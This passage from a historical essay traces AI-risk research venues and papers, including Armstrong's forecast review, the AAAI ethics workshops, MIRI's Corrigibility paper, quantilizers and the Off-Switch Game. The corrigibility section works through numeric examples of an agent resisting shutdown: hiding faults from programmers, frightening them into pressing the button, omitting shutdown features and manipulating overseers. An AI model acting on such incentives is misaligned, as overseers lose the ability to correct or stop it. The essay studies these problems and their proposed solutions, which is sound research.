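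In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle held that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. This argument doesn't limit what a computer can do, so Armstrong and colleagues drew their predictions from the intuitions behind it. One prediction was that researchers who manipulated labelled symbols and mistook the labels for understanding would fail. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that the method is open to abuse, because a sympathetic reader who knows how things turned out can extract the predictions that came true.

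Kurzweil's case had the most data. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 of his statements about 2009, and found 42 per cent of them true or weakly true. Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent) in another. Armstrong and colleagues thought the volunteers' result impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. They concluded that Kurzweil's model of computing trends deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

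Müller writes in his editorial that the five predictions did poorly, especially the optimistic ones, which is a harsher judgement than the article's. On Omohundro's prediction, for example, Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI with a harmless goal *could* develop the drives he described, but thought it harder to show that most AIs *would*. They noted that many people, though intelligent, don't try to become more rational or gain power, and that an AI might have similar motives. Like Bostrom, they thought an AI could tolerate some inconsistency. They added that it might choose not to become a strict utility maximiser, for fear of losing anything it valued that its utility function left out.

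They also considered the general warning about dangerous AI more credible because critics had so far failed to refute it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by their account, the people who had issued the warning were also the ones who found the flaws in the critics' replies.

### A spreadsheet error

The article also repeats results from Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study of 95 dated forecasts, taken from a collection of 257 predictions. Over a third of the dated forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. According to the article, experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts', with a spread of 26 years for one group and 27 for the other.

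The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset has no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a forecast rested on expert authority. An expert who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

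Armstrong supplied new figures for Grace's post. AGI researchers placed 54 per cent of their forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years held in every group except the last. He called the data incredibly sparse. The gap between the two groups of researchers may also exist because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

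Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the authors about how he had coded the data. He noted that Grace could find it only because they had published the spreadsheet. The journal's review had not caught it. Grace was reusing the data for her own research, which makes this one of the clearer examples of a reader correcting and building on work from the issue. She published the correction on a website two years after the article came out.

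### Brundage on the limits of machine ethics

Several contributors hoped to make AI safe by giving it good values or moral rules. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that this can make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. He attributed these limits to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any real machine, and the complexity of the world.

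People's moral judgements do not form a consistent system for a programmer to copy. Most people think they should keep promises and protect life, but they disagree about how small a danger justifies breaking a promise. A machine needs some threshold, and any that its designers choose will sometimes produce an answer that many people think is wrong. Training the machine on examples of human judgement doesn't remove the disagreement, because the examples contain it.

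Even a machine with perfect principles could apply them badly. Suppose it judges actions by their results and has ten options at each of twenty steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to examine, so it has to stop the search early or ignore most of them, and it may miss a harmful result. Simple rules need less computation, but cases will arise that nobody foresaw when writing them, and a machine that can make exceptions may make the wrong ones.

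Brundage also concluded that even a technical solution to machine ethics would not ensure good results for society. For instance, an owner might remove a machine's moral constraints to gain an advantage, or a rival might build a machine without them. These scenarios resemble the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled.

A defender of machine ethics can reply that nobody demands a guarantee from doctors or judges, and that a machine that behaves well more often is still an improvement. This is convincing for a machine whose mistakes people can notice and correct, but much less so for a superintelligence, where one mistake might be irreversible. Brundage's argument therefore counts against relying on machine ethics as the only safeguard, but not against most of the field's ordinary work. It also applies to Kornai's plan, since proving that a machine follows a principle doesn't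 help if the principle is wrong.

### Müller's doubts and his reason for continuing

Müller's editorial was unusually critical of the field. He called the word "singularity" discredited and wrote that it was turning into the trademark of an ideology, linked to forecasts that equated intelligence with computing power. The word remained in use in philosophy, however, and Müller himself later discussed a possible superintelligence leading to a "singularity" in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

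Müller worried more about the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, because proposals to make an AI friendly, confine it or trust it to be good all depend on that assumption. Critics of AI and many cognitive scientists had given reasons to doubt that AI would take that form. Müller also asked whether something that cannot feel pleasure or pain can have goals, beyond a utility function in the technical sense. If goals require such feelings, an AI with goals would deserve moral consideration, and people would need to justify confining it. Omohundro could answer that his argument needs only a machine that selects actions by their predicted results, whether or not it feels anything. But Müller's point still holds for systems that don't select actions that way, and the issue contains little about the risks they would pose.

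Müller then criticized the field by citing Yudkowsky's warning to resist making claims about all possible minds. He reasoned that the set of possible intelligent systems is larger still, so claims about all of them are even less safe. Calling a system "intelligent" reveals little about it, he argued, because intelligence is not a single quantity. And if the system is far more intelligent than people, they may be unable to understand or control it however much they learn. For these reasons, he feared that the papers would resemble theology.

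Müller argued that the stakes justified continuing the research. People would not board a plane if they knew it had a 3 per cent chance of crashing, so he thought even a small chance of human extinction was reason enough to study the danger. He added that this holds whether or not AGI researchers are on the right path, although their success would make the work more urgent. The comparison shows that the risk would be worth reducing, but it doesn't answer his own objection, because a passenger can avoid the danger by not boarding, while Müller had just questioned whether research could tell anyone how to avoid the danger from AI. He concluded more modestly that "cautious progress is better than nothing".

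### A survey in a physics journal

The issue had no overview of proposed solutions, so Müller's editorial referred readers to *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by two of the issue's contributors, Sotala and Yampolskiy, which MIRI had published as a technical report in 2013. The survey summarises the arguments that AGI could cause a catastrophe and then reviews the proposed responses, which fall into three groups: actions by society, such as regulation; external constraints on an AGI, such as confinement; and designs meant to make an AGI safe from within. The last two match the division that Chalmers had used in 2010, but the survey covers far more proposals, including many that had appeared only on websites.

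The journal version of the survey came out in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, in a volume dated 2015. The journal was then publishing invited comments on broad subjects, so its editors probably asked for the survey, but why it went to physicists remains unclear. An invitation would have given the authors room for a very long article and spared them from persuading an AI or philosophy journal that the subject belonged there. But few AI researchers or philosophers would have come across the fullest guide to the field by browsing a physics journal.

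### No second AGI-Impacts

The organisers advertised AGI-Impacts as the first conference on its subject, which suggests that they had a series in mind. Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* instead describes it as the second part of AGI-12. FHI does not appear to have held another AGI-Impacts conference. Müller's next conference in Oxford, in September 2013, was part of his series on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the AGI conferences moved to other cities.

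In 2016 CRC Press republished the journal issue's nine papers in a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Müller, with two additional chapters. One was about long-term strategies for ending the risk from a very rapid intelligence explosion, and the other had a title beginning with the word "Singularity".

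## The AAAI workshops on AI and ethics, 2015 to 2017

AGI-Impacts had no successor, but from January 2015 people who wrote about AI risk had a new meeting to send papers to. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had hosted the 2005 machine ethics symposium, held a workshop on AI and ethics at its annual conference in 2015, 2016 and 2017. The conference covers all of AI, and most attendees work on subjects such as planning, robotics or machine learning. The workshop gave them a chance to hear arguments that had previously circulated mainly among philosophers, AGI builders and LessWrong readers.

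### A workshop inside a mainstream conference

The 2015 conference, AAAI-15, took place in Austin, Texas. As Koenig, Bonet and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, it received 1,991 submissions, 40 per cent more than the previous record. More than a thousand reviewers chose 539 of them (27 per cent).

Papers for the ethics workshop did not go through this competition. Researchers had until June 2014 to propose a workshop, according to the call for proposals that wong (2014) posted to a mailing list as *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. Authors then had until 14 October to send papers to the workshop's organisers. AAAI also offered to refer rejected main-conference papers to the workshops. The ethics workshop was one of 16 in 2015, most of which lasted a day, according to *Reports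 on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). An author could therefore reach AAAI's members without persuading a main-conference reviewer that AI risk was a proper subject for research, but the paper would appear in an AAAI technical report rather than in the main proceedings.

Koenig and colleagues grouped the workshop with other events on AI and society, including a debate on autonomous weapons and a tutorial on technological unemployment. They noted that recent press coverage had made discussion of AI's future timely.

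The organisers were established AI researchers. *AAAI Workshop*, in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists Toby Walsh as editor of the 2015 papers. For 2016, RankDBLP lists seven people: Walsh, Stuart Russell, Benjamin Kuipers, Moshe Vardi, Illah Nourbakhsh, Sven Koenig and Blai Bonet. Koenig and Bonet had been programme chairs of AAAI-15, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Walsh, Russell, Kuipers and Koenig later served on the programme committee of AIES (2018), the conference that followed the workshops.

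### The Stanford symposium of 2014

In March 2014, ten months before the first workshop, AAAI hosted a symposium on safe AI at Stanford University. Mark Waser chaired the meeting, which was titled "Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement". It was part of AAAI's spring series of small meetings, which take place apart from the annual conference, so few people from other fields were likely to drop in.

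Waser's call for papers, *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems & Self-Improvement*, invited work on building a machine that improves itself step by step and has safe or moral motives. The call favoured implementable designs and ruled out arguments about conscious experience. Steve Omohundro gave an invited talk, which he posted as *Stanford AAAI Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2014). According to Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Reports of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, most participants thought it was too early to try to build a complete safe, self-improving machine. All agreed that reaching that goal in good time was critically important, and said they would like to attend further symposia on the subject.

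dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2014* lists ten papers. In one, Daniel Dewey argued that designing good rewards becomes both harder and more important as learning machines become more capable and more independent. In another, Richard Loosemore attacked scenarios in which an AI that must make people happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. He held that a machine which took its instructions so literally, against all the evidence of what people meant, would be too incoherent to become superintelligent. Writers on AI risk had a reply, which is that a machine can know exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Loosemore's argument has more force against designs in which the machine has to work out its goal by interpreting instructions.

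The symposium preceded the workshops and shared their subject and sponsor, but there is little sign of a direct link. The organisers were different, and none of the symposium's authors appears in the lists of papers for the 2015 or 2016 workshop. Several of these authors, including Waser, Loosemore and András Kornai, were closer to the AGI community than to the mainstream researchers who organised the workshops.

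### What the papers were about

The three workshops published 35 papers. AAAI lists the 14 from 2015 on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, and the 11 from 2016 and 10 from 2017 on two pages titled *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The table groups the papers by main subject, judged in most cases from the title alone. "Catastrophic risk" covers papers on how to control a very capable AI or give it safe goals.

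| Main subject | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine ethics | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Teaching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Papers on catastrophic risk made up 36 per cent of the programme in both 2015 and 2016, and 10 per cent in 2017. The comparable share at AGI-12 was 8 per cent. Four papers are hard to classify: one on teaching human values to machines through stories, one on playing games against a superintelligence, one on value alignment and accountability, and one on standards for managing AI risk. Counting all four as risk papers would raise the share to 55 per cent in 2016 and 30 per cent in 2017, so it would still fall in the last year.

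The workshops had a new audience, but most of the people who wrote about AI risk for them had written about it before. The 2015 authors on AI risk were Stuart Armstrong, Bill Hibbard, Kaj Sotala, the physicist Max Tegmark, and a team from MIRI writing with Armstrong. In 2016 they were Sotala, Roman Yampolskiy, and three people from MIRI's circle.

The University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015) is a Liverpool speaker's account of the first workshop. Nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five. Speakers asked, for example, whether a computer advising that person might lie to bring about the better result. Other talks were about building ethics into a machine. The Liverpool group had written a filter that removes a robot's unethical options, and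 had proved that it worked as intended by using model checking, which automatically examines every state a program can reach. In the discussion afterwards, people questioned whether a separate ethical layer could cope with more complicated situations.

### *Corrigibility* and the shutdown problem

Omohundro had pointed out in 2008 that an agent with almost any lasting goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI's *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asked how to design an agent without that reason. MIRI posted the paper online after the workshop had accepted it but before the meeting in Austin (MIRI, *New paper*).

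An agent is corrigible, in their sense, if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites its own code or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues rejected one obvious solution, which was to add penalties for deception to the agent's utility function. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that fell outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

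Programmers could instead make the agent uncertain about its goal, as Dewey had proposed in 2011, so that it would learn from what they told it. This fails if they make a mistake in the rule it learns by. For example, they might tell the agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop any alarming behaviour by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

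To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues reduced it to a single button. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, *N*, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function, *S*, which rewards it for shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
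2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent could hide a fault from them, losing 1 in work but cutting the chance to 10 per cent. Or it could frighten them, also losing 1 but raising the chance to 90 per cent. The last three columns give the expected utility of each action.

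| First action | Value of work | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | With correction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave normally | 10 | 50% | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Hide a fault | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Frighten the programmers | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent hides the fault if shutdown is worth 2 and frightens the programmers if it is worth 20. Soares and colleagues proved that for any manipulation of this kind that loses the agent some utility, a low enough or high enough shutdown reward makes it worthwhile. They thought too high a reward could be very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach the shutdown button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

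A reward of exactly 10 would solve the problem in this example, but an agent's prospects change as it runs. If it won a lottery, it could achieve much more by continuing to work, and would again have a reason to protect itself from the button.

### The correction term and how it fails

Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variation on a technique of Armstrong's, utility indifference, which adjusts the reward to match the agent's prospects. The combined utility is:

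- *N*, if nobody presses the button
- *S* + *f*, if somebody does

where

*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody does)

The agent calculates both expectations for each first action it considers. In the example, with shutdown worth 2, behaving normally gives *f* = 10 − 2 = 8. Being shut down is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as continuing to work. Hiding the fault gives *f* = 9 − 2 = 7, so both outcomes are worth 9. The chance that the button is pressed no longer affects the result, and the agent behaves normally.

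They proved that this agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, because *f* is fixed by then and the agent ranks its remaining options by *S* alone. They also proved that it will not accept even the smallest loss on its normal goal to change the chance of a press. Until it sees a press, it acts exactly like an agent that has the normal goal and is certain nobody will press the button.

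That last property causes the failures. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but this would reduce normal utility by 0.01. Without this feature, the machines would keep running after someone pressed the button, and *S* would be −1,000. The agent still leaves the feature out because the correction term rises to offset the low value of *S*, so leaving it out is worth 10 and including it is worth 9.99. The design therefore fails the fourth requirement completely.

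The agent may also try to control which events coincide with a button press. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button is then left unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction term makes being shut down worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it cannot affect the coin. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever one went badly. If it expected people to shut it down after what it counted as good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

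Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might prevent the trick with the coin. They were less hopeful about getting the agent to maintain its shutdown system, because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses by being shut down. The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict, since somebody has to decide how much normal work an agent should give up to maintain that system. An agent that protected the system at any cost might spend enormous resources checking it repeatedly. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear for an agent constructing a building, because stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

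The paper gave other researchers a formula, five requirements and an exact account of which requirements the formula fails, though it did not solve its problem. The speaker from Liverpool restated the problem without mentioning superintelligence, saying that while an AI is learning, its utility function might lead it to avoid situations in which a human trainer would force it to make choices that seem to score lower. That version of the problem was relevant to anyone who trained a machine with human supervision.

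Aran Nayebi proposed a later solution in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He replaced the balancing term with five separate utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on the others. Nayebi proved limits on how often such an agent would break these rules, even over many steps and when it creates other agents. He also proved that no general procedure can tell whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. Putting obedience ahead of the task resolves the conflict that Soares and colleagues found, but designers still have to specify each of the five utilities correctly.

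### Two other papers on goals from 2015

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths, thinks each equally likely, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it knows that its programmers will answer "cake", asking them has an expected value of 1, while causing three deaths without asking has an expected value of 1.5 (half of 3), so it avoids the question. Armstrong's indifferent agent has a correction term like the one in *Corrigibility*, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

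Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* adapts the equations of AIXI so that an agent learns to predict its own future evaluations. He proposed this to stop the agent from tampering with the source of its rewards.

### The 2016 workshop and the Future of Life Institute

The second workshop took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the call and a tentative schedule in *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016). The topics included "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity", military uses of AI, and AI's effects on work.

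The morning schedule had submitted papers and talks. In her report on the day, *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (2016), Ariel Conn of FLI called Walsh's talk, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", perhaps the most contested. Walsh, one of the organisers, expected superintelligent machines but not an intelligence explosion. He argued that people know far more than they used to but have not become faster learners. A new language, for instance, is as hard to learn as it ever was. He therefore saw no reason to think that machines would be better at improving their own ability to learn. He also made the point about shrinking gains that Drew McDermott had made against Chalmers.

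As with the "teaching explosion" that Chalmers discussed, the comparison with human learners may fail because people can redesign a machine. Members of the audience argued with Walsh during and after the talk. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that both sides could be right, since Walsh was saying an explosion might not happen and his critics were saying it might.

In the afternoon, researchers with FLI grants presented their projects. Many of them worked in machine learning or other mainstream areas of AI and had no earlier connection with the writing on superintelligence. Fuxin Li was looking for ways to limit the errors that image recognition programs trained on huge collections of pictures make when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to a picture of one person's face can make a system mistake it for someone else's.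 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who had been writing about more advanced AI, spoke in the same sessions.

The day ended with a panel on what safety researchers should do next. It included AAAI president Tom Dietterich, Soares and Yampolskiy. The panellists and audience discussed how to keep people from misusing AI or hacking a well-behaved system. They wondered, for example, how anyone could be sure that a program that helps voters choose a candidate was not secretly promoting one.

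Li and Rubinstein described faults in systems that already existed, and other researchers could test a proposed remedy by experiment. This style of research became dominant in the deep-learning turn. However, all 11 papers in the proceedings come from the morning programme. Machine learning researchers spoke at the workshop in the afternoon but published their results elsewhere.

### Quantilizers

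Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* that morning. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, describes an AI that has to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Its utility function counts profit but not the harm a crash does to people. A maximiser picks the plan that scores highest, so it will choose the most profitable plan even if that plan causes a crash.

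Taylor's alternative begins with a base distribution, which assigns each plan a probability, such as how often human traders would choose it. The designers also pick a fraction *q*. A quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps those at the top whose probabilities add up to *q*. It then picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability. With *q* = 0.01, it draws from the best 1 per cent of what the traders might do.

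No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The plans outside the top group drop to zero, and the probability of each plan inside it is divided by *q*. Multiplying each probability by the harm that the plan would do and adding up the results gives the main guarantee:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) ÷ *q*

This holds for any non-negative cost, including one the designers have not thought of. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee has higher expected utility.

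Suppose there are a million equally likely trading plans, with profits spread evenly between nothing and $100,000. One plan earns slightly more than any other but causes a crash that costs other people $1 billion.

| Method | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected cost | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the traders (*q* = 1) | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | $95,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
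| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | $99,500 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | −$500 |
| Maximiser | Just over $100,000 | Certain | $1 billion | About −$1 billion |

The 10 per cent quantilizer earns nearly twice as much as the traders and keeps the risk small. Reducing *q* to 1 per cent adds only $4,500 to the profit but multiplies the expected harm by ten. In practice, the designers cannot choose the best *q* from such a table, because they do not know how much harm a plan would do if they have not foreseen its danger. They need at least a rough idea of how much harm the base distribution does.

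The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base distribution. If the designers built plans from random actions, a large share of the plans might be harmful, and dividing that harm by *q* would give a very weak limit. Human behaviour is a safer base, but it restricts what the machine can achieve. If people would hit on a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a trillion to find the cure reliably, and the guarantee then allows a trillion times the normal harm. The designers also have to apply the method to whole plans, because a machine that quantilizes each of ten successive choices at 10 per cent could make a disastrous sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

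Designers would probably have to use a program that had learned to imitate people, since nobody can list the probability of everything a person might do. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell described a weakness of this approach in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They studied agents that are penalized for departing from an imitator, a method related to quantilization that developers use to train language models. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives strange actions a noticeable probability because it cannot rule out that a person would take them. A capable agent can exploit this to behave in ways that no person would while incurring only a small penalty. The same error would weaken Taylor's guarantee. If traders would cause a crash one time in a million but the imitator puts the chance at one in a thousand, a 1 per cent quantilizer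 could cause a crash one time in ten.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares also contributed *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to the 2016 workshop. They modelled a universe of separate regions that contain resources, and showed that an agent with no interest in what happens in a region will still usually take its resources to use elsewhere, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields.

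### *The Off-Switch Game*

The third workshop took place in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, and Walsh was again the editor (AAAI, 2017). Its one clear paper on controlling a very capable AI, *The Off-Switch Game*, came from the University of California, Berkeley, rather than from MIRI or FHI. In it, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell showed that a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's decision as evidence. For example, if an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1, acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, but letting a well-informed person decide is worth 0.6.

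The incentive to defer to the person disappears if the robot becomes certain of its goal, and it weakens if the person often makes mistakes. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection in 2015, arguing that uncertainty does not help if the programmers have misdescribed how the robot should learn what people want. A robot that is confident in the wrong conclusion has no reason to defer to the person.

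Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also published the paper in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences, where it competed for acceptance with papers from across AI.

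## What happened to the venues and their authors after 2016

Once papers like *The Off-Switch Game* could get into AI's main conferences, authors had less need for the small venues where AI risk writing had developed. Few of those venues closed, and most kept covering their usual subjects, but much of the research on AI risk moved elsewhere.

### The AGI conferences and their journal

The AGI conferences still take place every year. AGI Society's *AGI-26* lists the nineteenth for 27 to 30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. The call for papers, AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference*, describes the series almost exactly as the organisers did in 2012. At that time, the goal of building AGI set them apart from most of the field, but by 2026 companies such as OpenAI were pursuing it with far larger budgets.

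The 2025 AGI conference, in Reykjavik, produced two volumes of proceedings, and dblp lists 38 papers in the first and 34 in the second. According to the publisher's description, reviewers chose these 72 from 179 submissions.

Judging by their titles, seven of the 72 papers (10 per cent) are mainly about safety or an agent's goals, compared with 8 per cent in 2012. Including three borderline titles raises the share to 14 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in 2012. The subject's share of the papers was therefore about the same as 13 years earlier, although far more people were working on it by then.

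Five of the seven papers are plainly about safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Twelve titles contain the word "consciousness", while only four mention large language models, the systems that most alignment researchers were studying by 2025.

The conference also had a half-day workshop on alignment. In PhilEvents' *Visualizing AI Alignment*, the workshop's organisers asked for short briefs by 24 July, seventeen days before the event, and allowed each author three minutes to speak. They planned to publish the briefs in a special issue of a journal they had not yet chosen.

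Pei Wang still edits the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The Artificial General Intelligence Society's home page for the journal gives a rejection rate of more than 30 per cent. The journal probably doesn't reject most submissions, or it would advertise a higher figure. The page lists six articles from the early 2020s, none with a title about safety. In November 2025 the journal published a special issue on cognitive architectures, a topic that also filled much of AGI-12. The two-page *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures Editorial* (Lebiere, 2025) introduced the issue. A further issue, *Volume 16 (2026)*, came out in May 2026.

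### The philosophy and AI journals

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* reused the format of its singularity symposium for other subjects. In 2018 Chalmers published another target article there, "The Meta-Problem of Consciousness", and commentators replied in later issues. The article is about why people believe consciousness is so hard to explain, which has little bearing on the dangers of AI.

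*Minds and Machines* still occasionally publishes work related to AI risk. One well-known example is "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than search for the one true moral theory to build into a machine. This is one answer to Brundage's point about conflicting moral judgements. The disagreement then becomes one about which procedure is fair, a question on which philosophers at least have an existing literature.

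The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* continued as a general AI journal after Müller's 2014 issue on AI risk, and it does not appear to have run another. The supply of papers for such journals also changed. FHI closed in April 2024, after about four years in which Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money.

### From a workshop to a conference on AI, ethics and society

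The AAAI workshops on ethics grew into a full conference, run jointly by AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced it on 20 September, with papers due by 31 October. The meeting was planned for the following February in New Orleans, next to AAAI's main conference.

The 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society received 162 papers and accepted 61 (38 per cent), according to the acceptance figures listed with its proceedings. The last of the workshops had published ten. Authors also gained more from acceptance, since their papers now appeared in conference proceedings instead of a workshop's technical report.

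The conference covered catastrophic risk from the start, among many other subjects. The summary of *Proceedings of the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (Furman, 2018) mentions value alignment and "controlling AI" along with moral decision making and the effects of AI on the workforce. dblp's *AIES 2018* lists two invited talks, one on whether robots will take people's jobs and one on ethical problems "beyond value alignment". Huw Price, a philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, was one of the four editors of the proceedings.

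Some authors and organisers from the earlier venues wrote about AI risk after 2016. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had run the practical side of AGI-Impacts, argued with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous because it may encourage the careless competition that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can write a contract that foresees every situation, so courts and social norms fill the gaps, but a machine can't rely on these unless somebody supplies them.

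Other papers were about systems already in use. The first talks in AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) are on bias in software that classifies text, the rights of service robots, and international regulation. By its eighth meeting, in Madrid in October 2025, the conference had grown so much that AAAI's *Archives* divide the main track into parts. The first title in AIES's *Poster Sessions* (2025) contains the phrase "high-risk", which there refers to a legal category in the European Union's AI Act. Measuring attention to catastrophe by searching for the word "risk" would therefore overestimate it.

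These few titles do not show what share of the papers in either year were about catastrophic risk, but they are consistent with the trend at the workshops, where that share had fallen sharply in the last year.

AAAI's main conference had a separate track on AI alignment in 2025, and the papers fill a 586-page issue of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The organisers repeated the track for 2026 (AAAI, *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*). Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces part of the call, in which the organisers said that researchers need to understand the risks of increasingly capable AI and find ways to reduce them.

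Ten years earlier, an author would most likely have sent such a paper to the ethics workshop. But "alignment" covers more than AI risk. The first topic in the call is how to model the preferences of a diverse set of people, which someone can study to make an ordinary chatbot more agreeable. The 586 pages therefore show that AAAI accepts alignment as proper AI research, but not how much of the track concerns loss of control.

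### MIRI's move to technical research

Before the deep-learning turn, MIRI changed the kind of research it did. In 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed the change with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both later worked on machine learning safety. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

Muehlhauser said that at the beginning of 2013 he had switched from favouring strategy research, which asks how AI might develop and how people should respond, to favouring technical research, partly because he expected nobody else to do the technical work. He also thought people could learn some strategic facts, such as how much extra effort it takes to turn a working AGI into a friendly one, only by trying to design a safe system. He believed that technical problems attracted more capable people, whom he could then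 interest in strategy, and he was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for that purpose. FHI and other groups had meanwhile taken over much of the strategic work.

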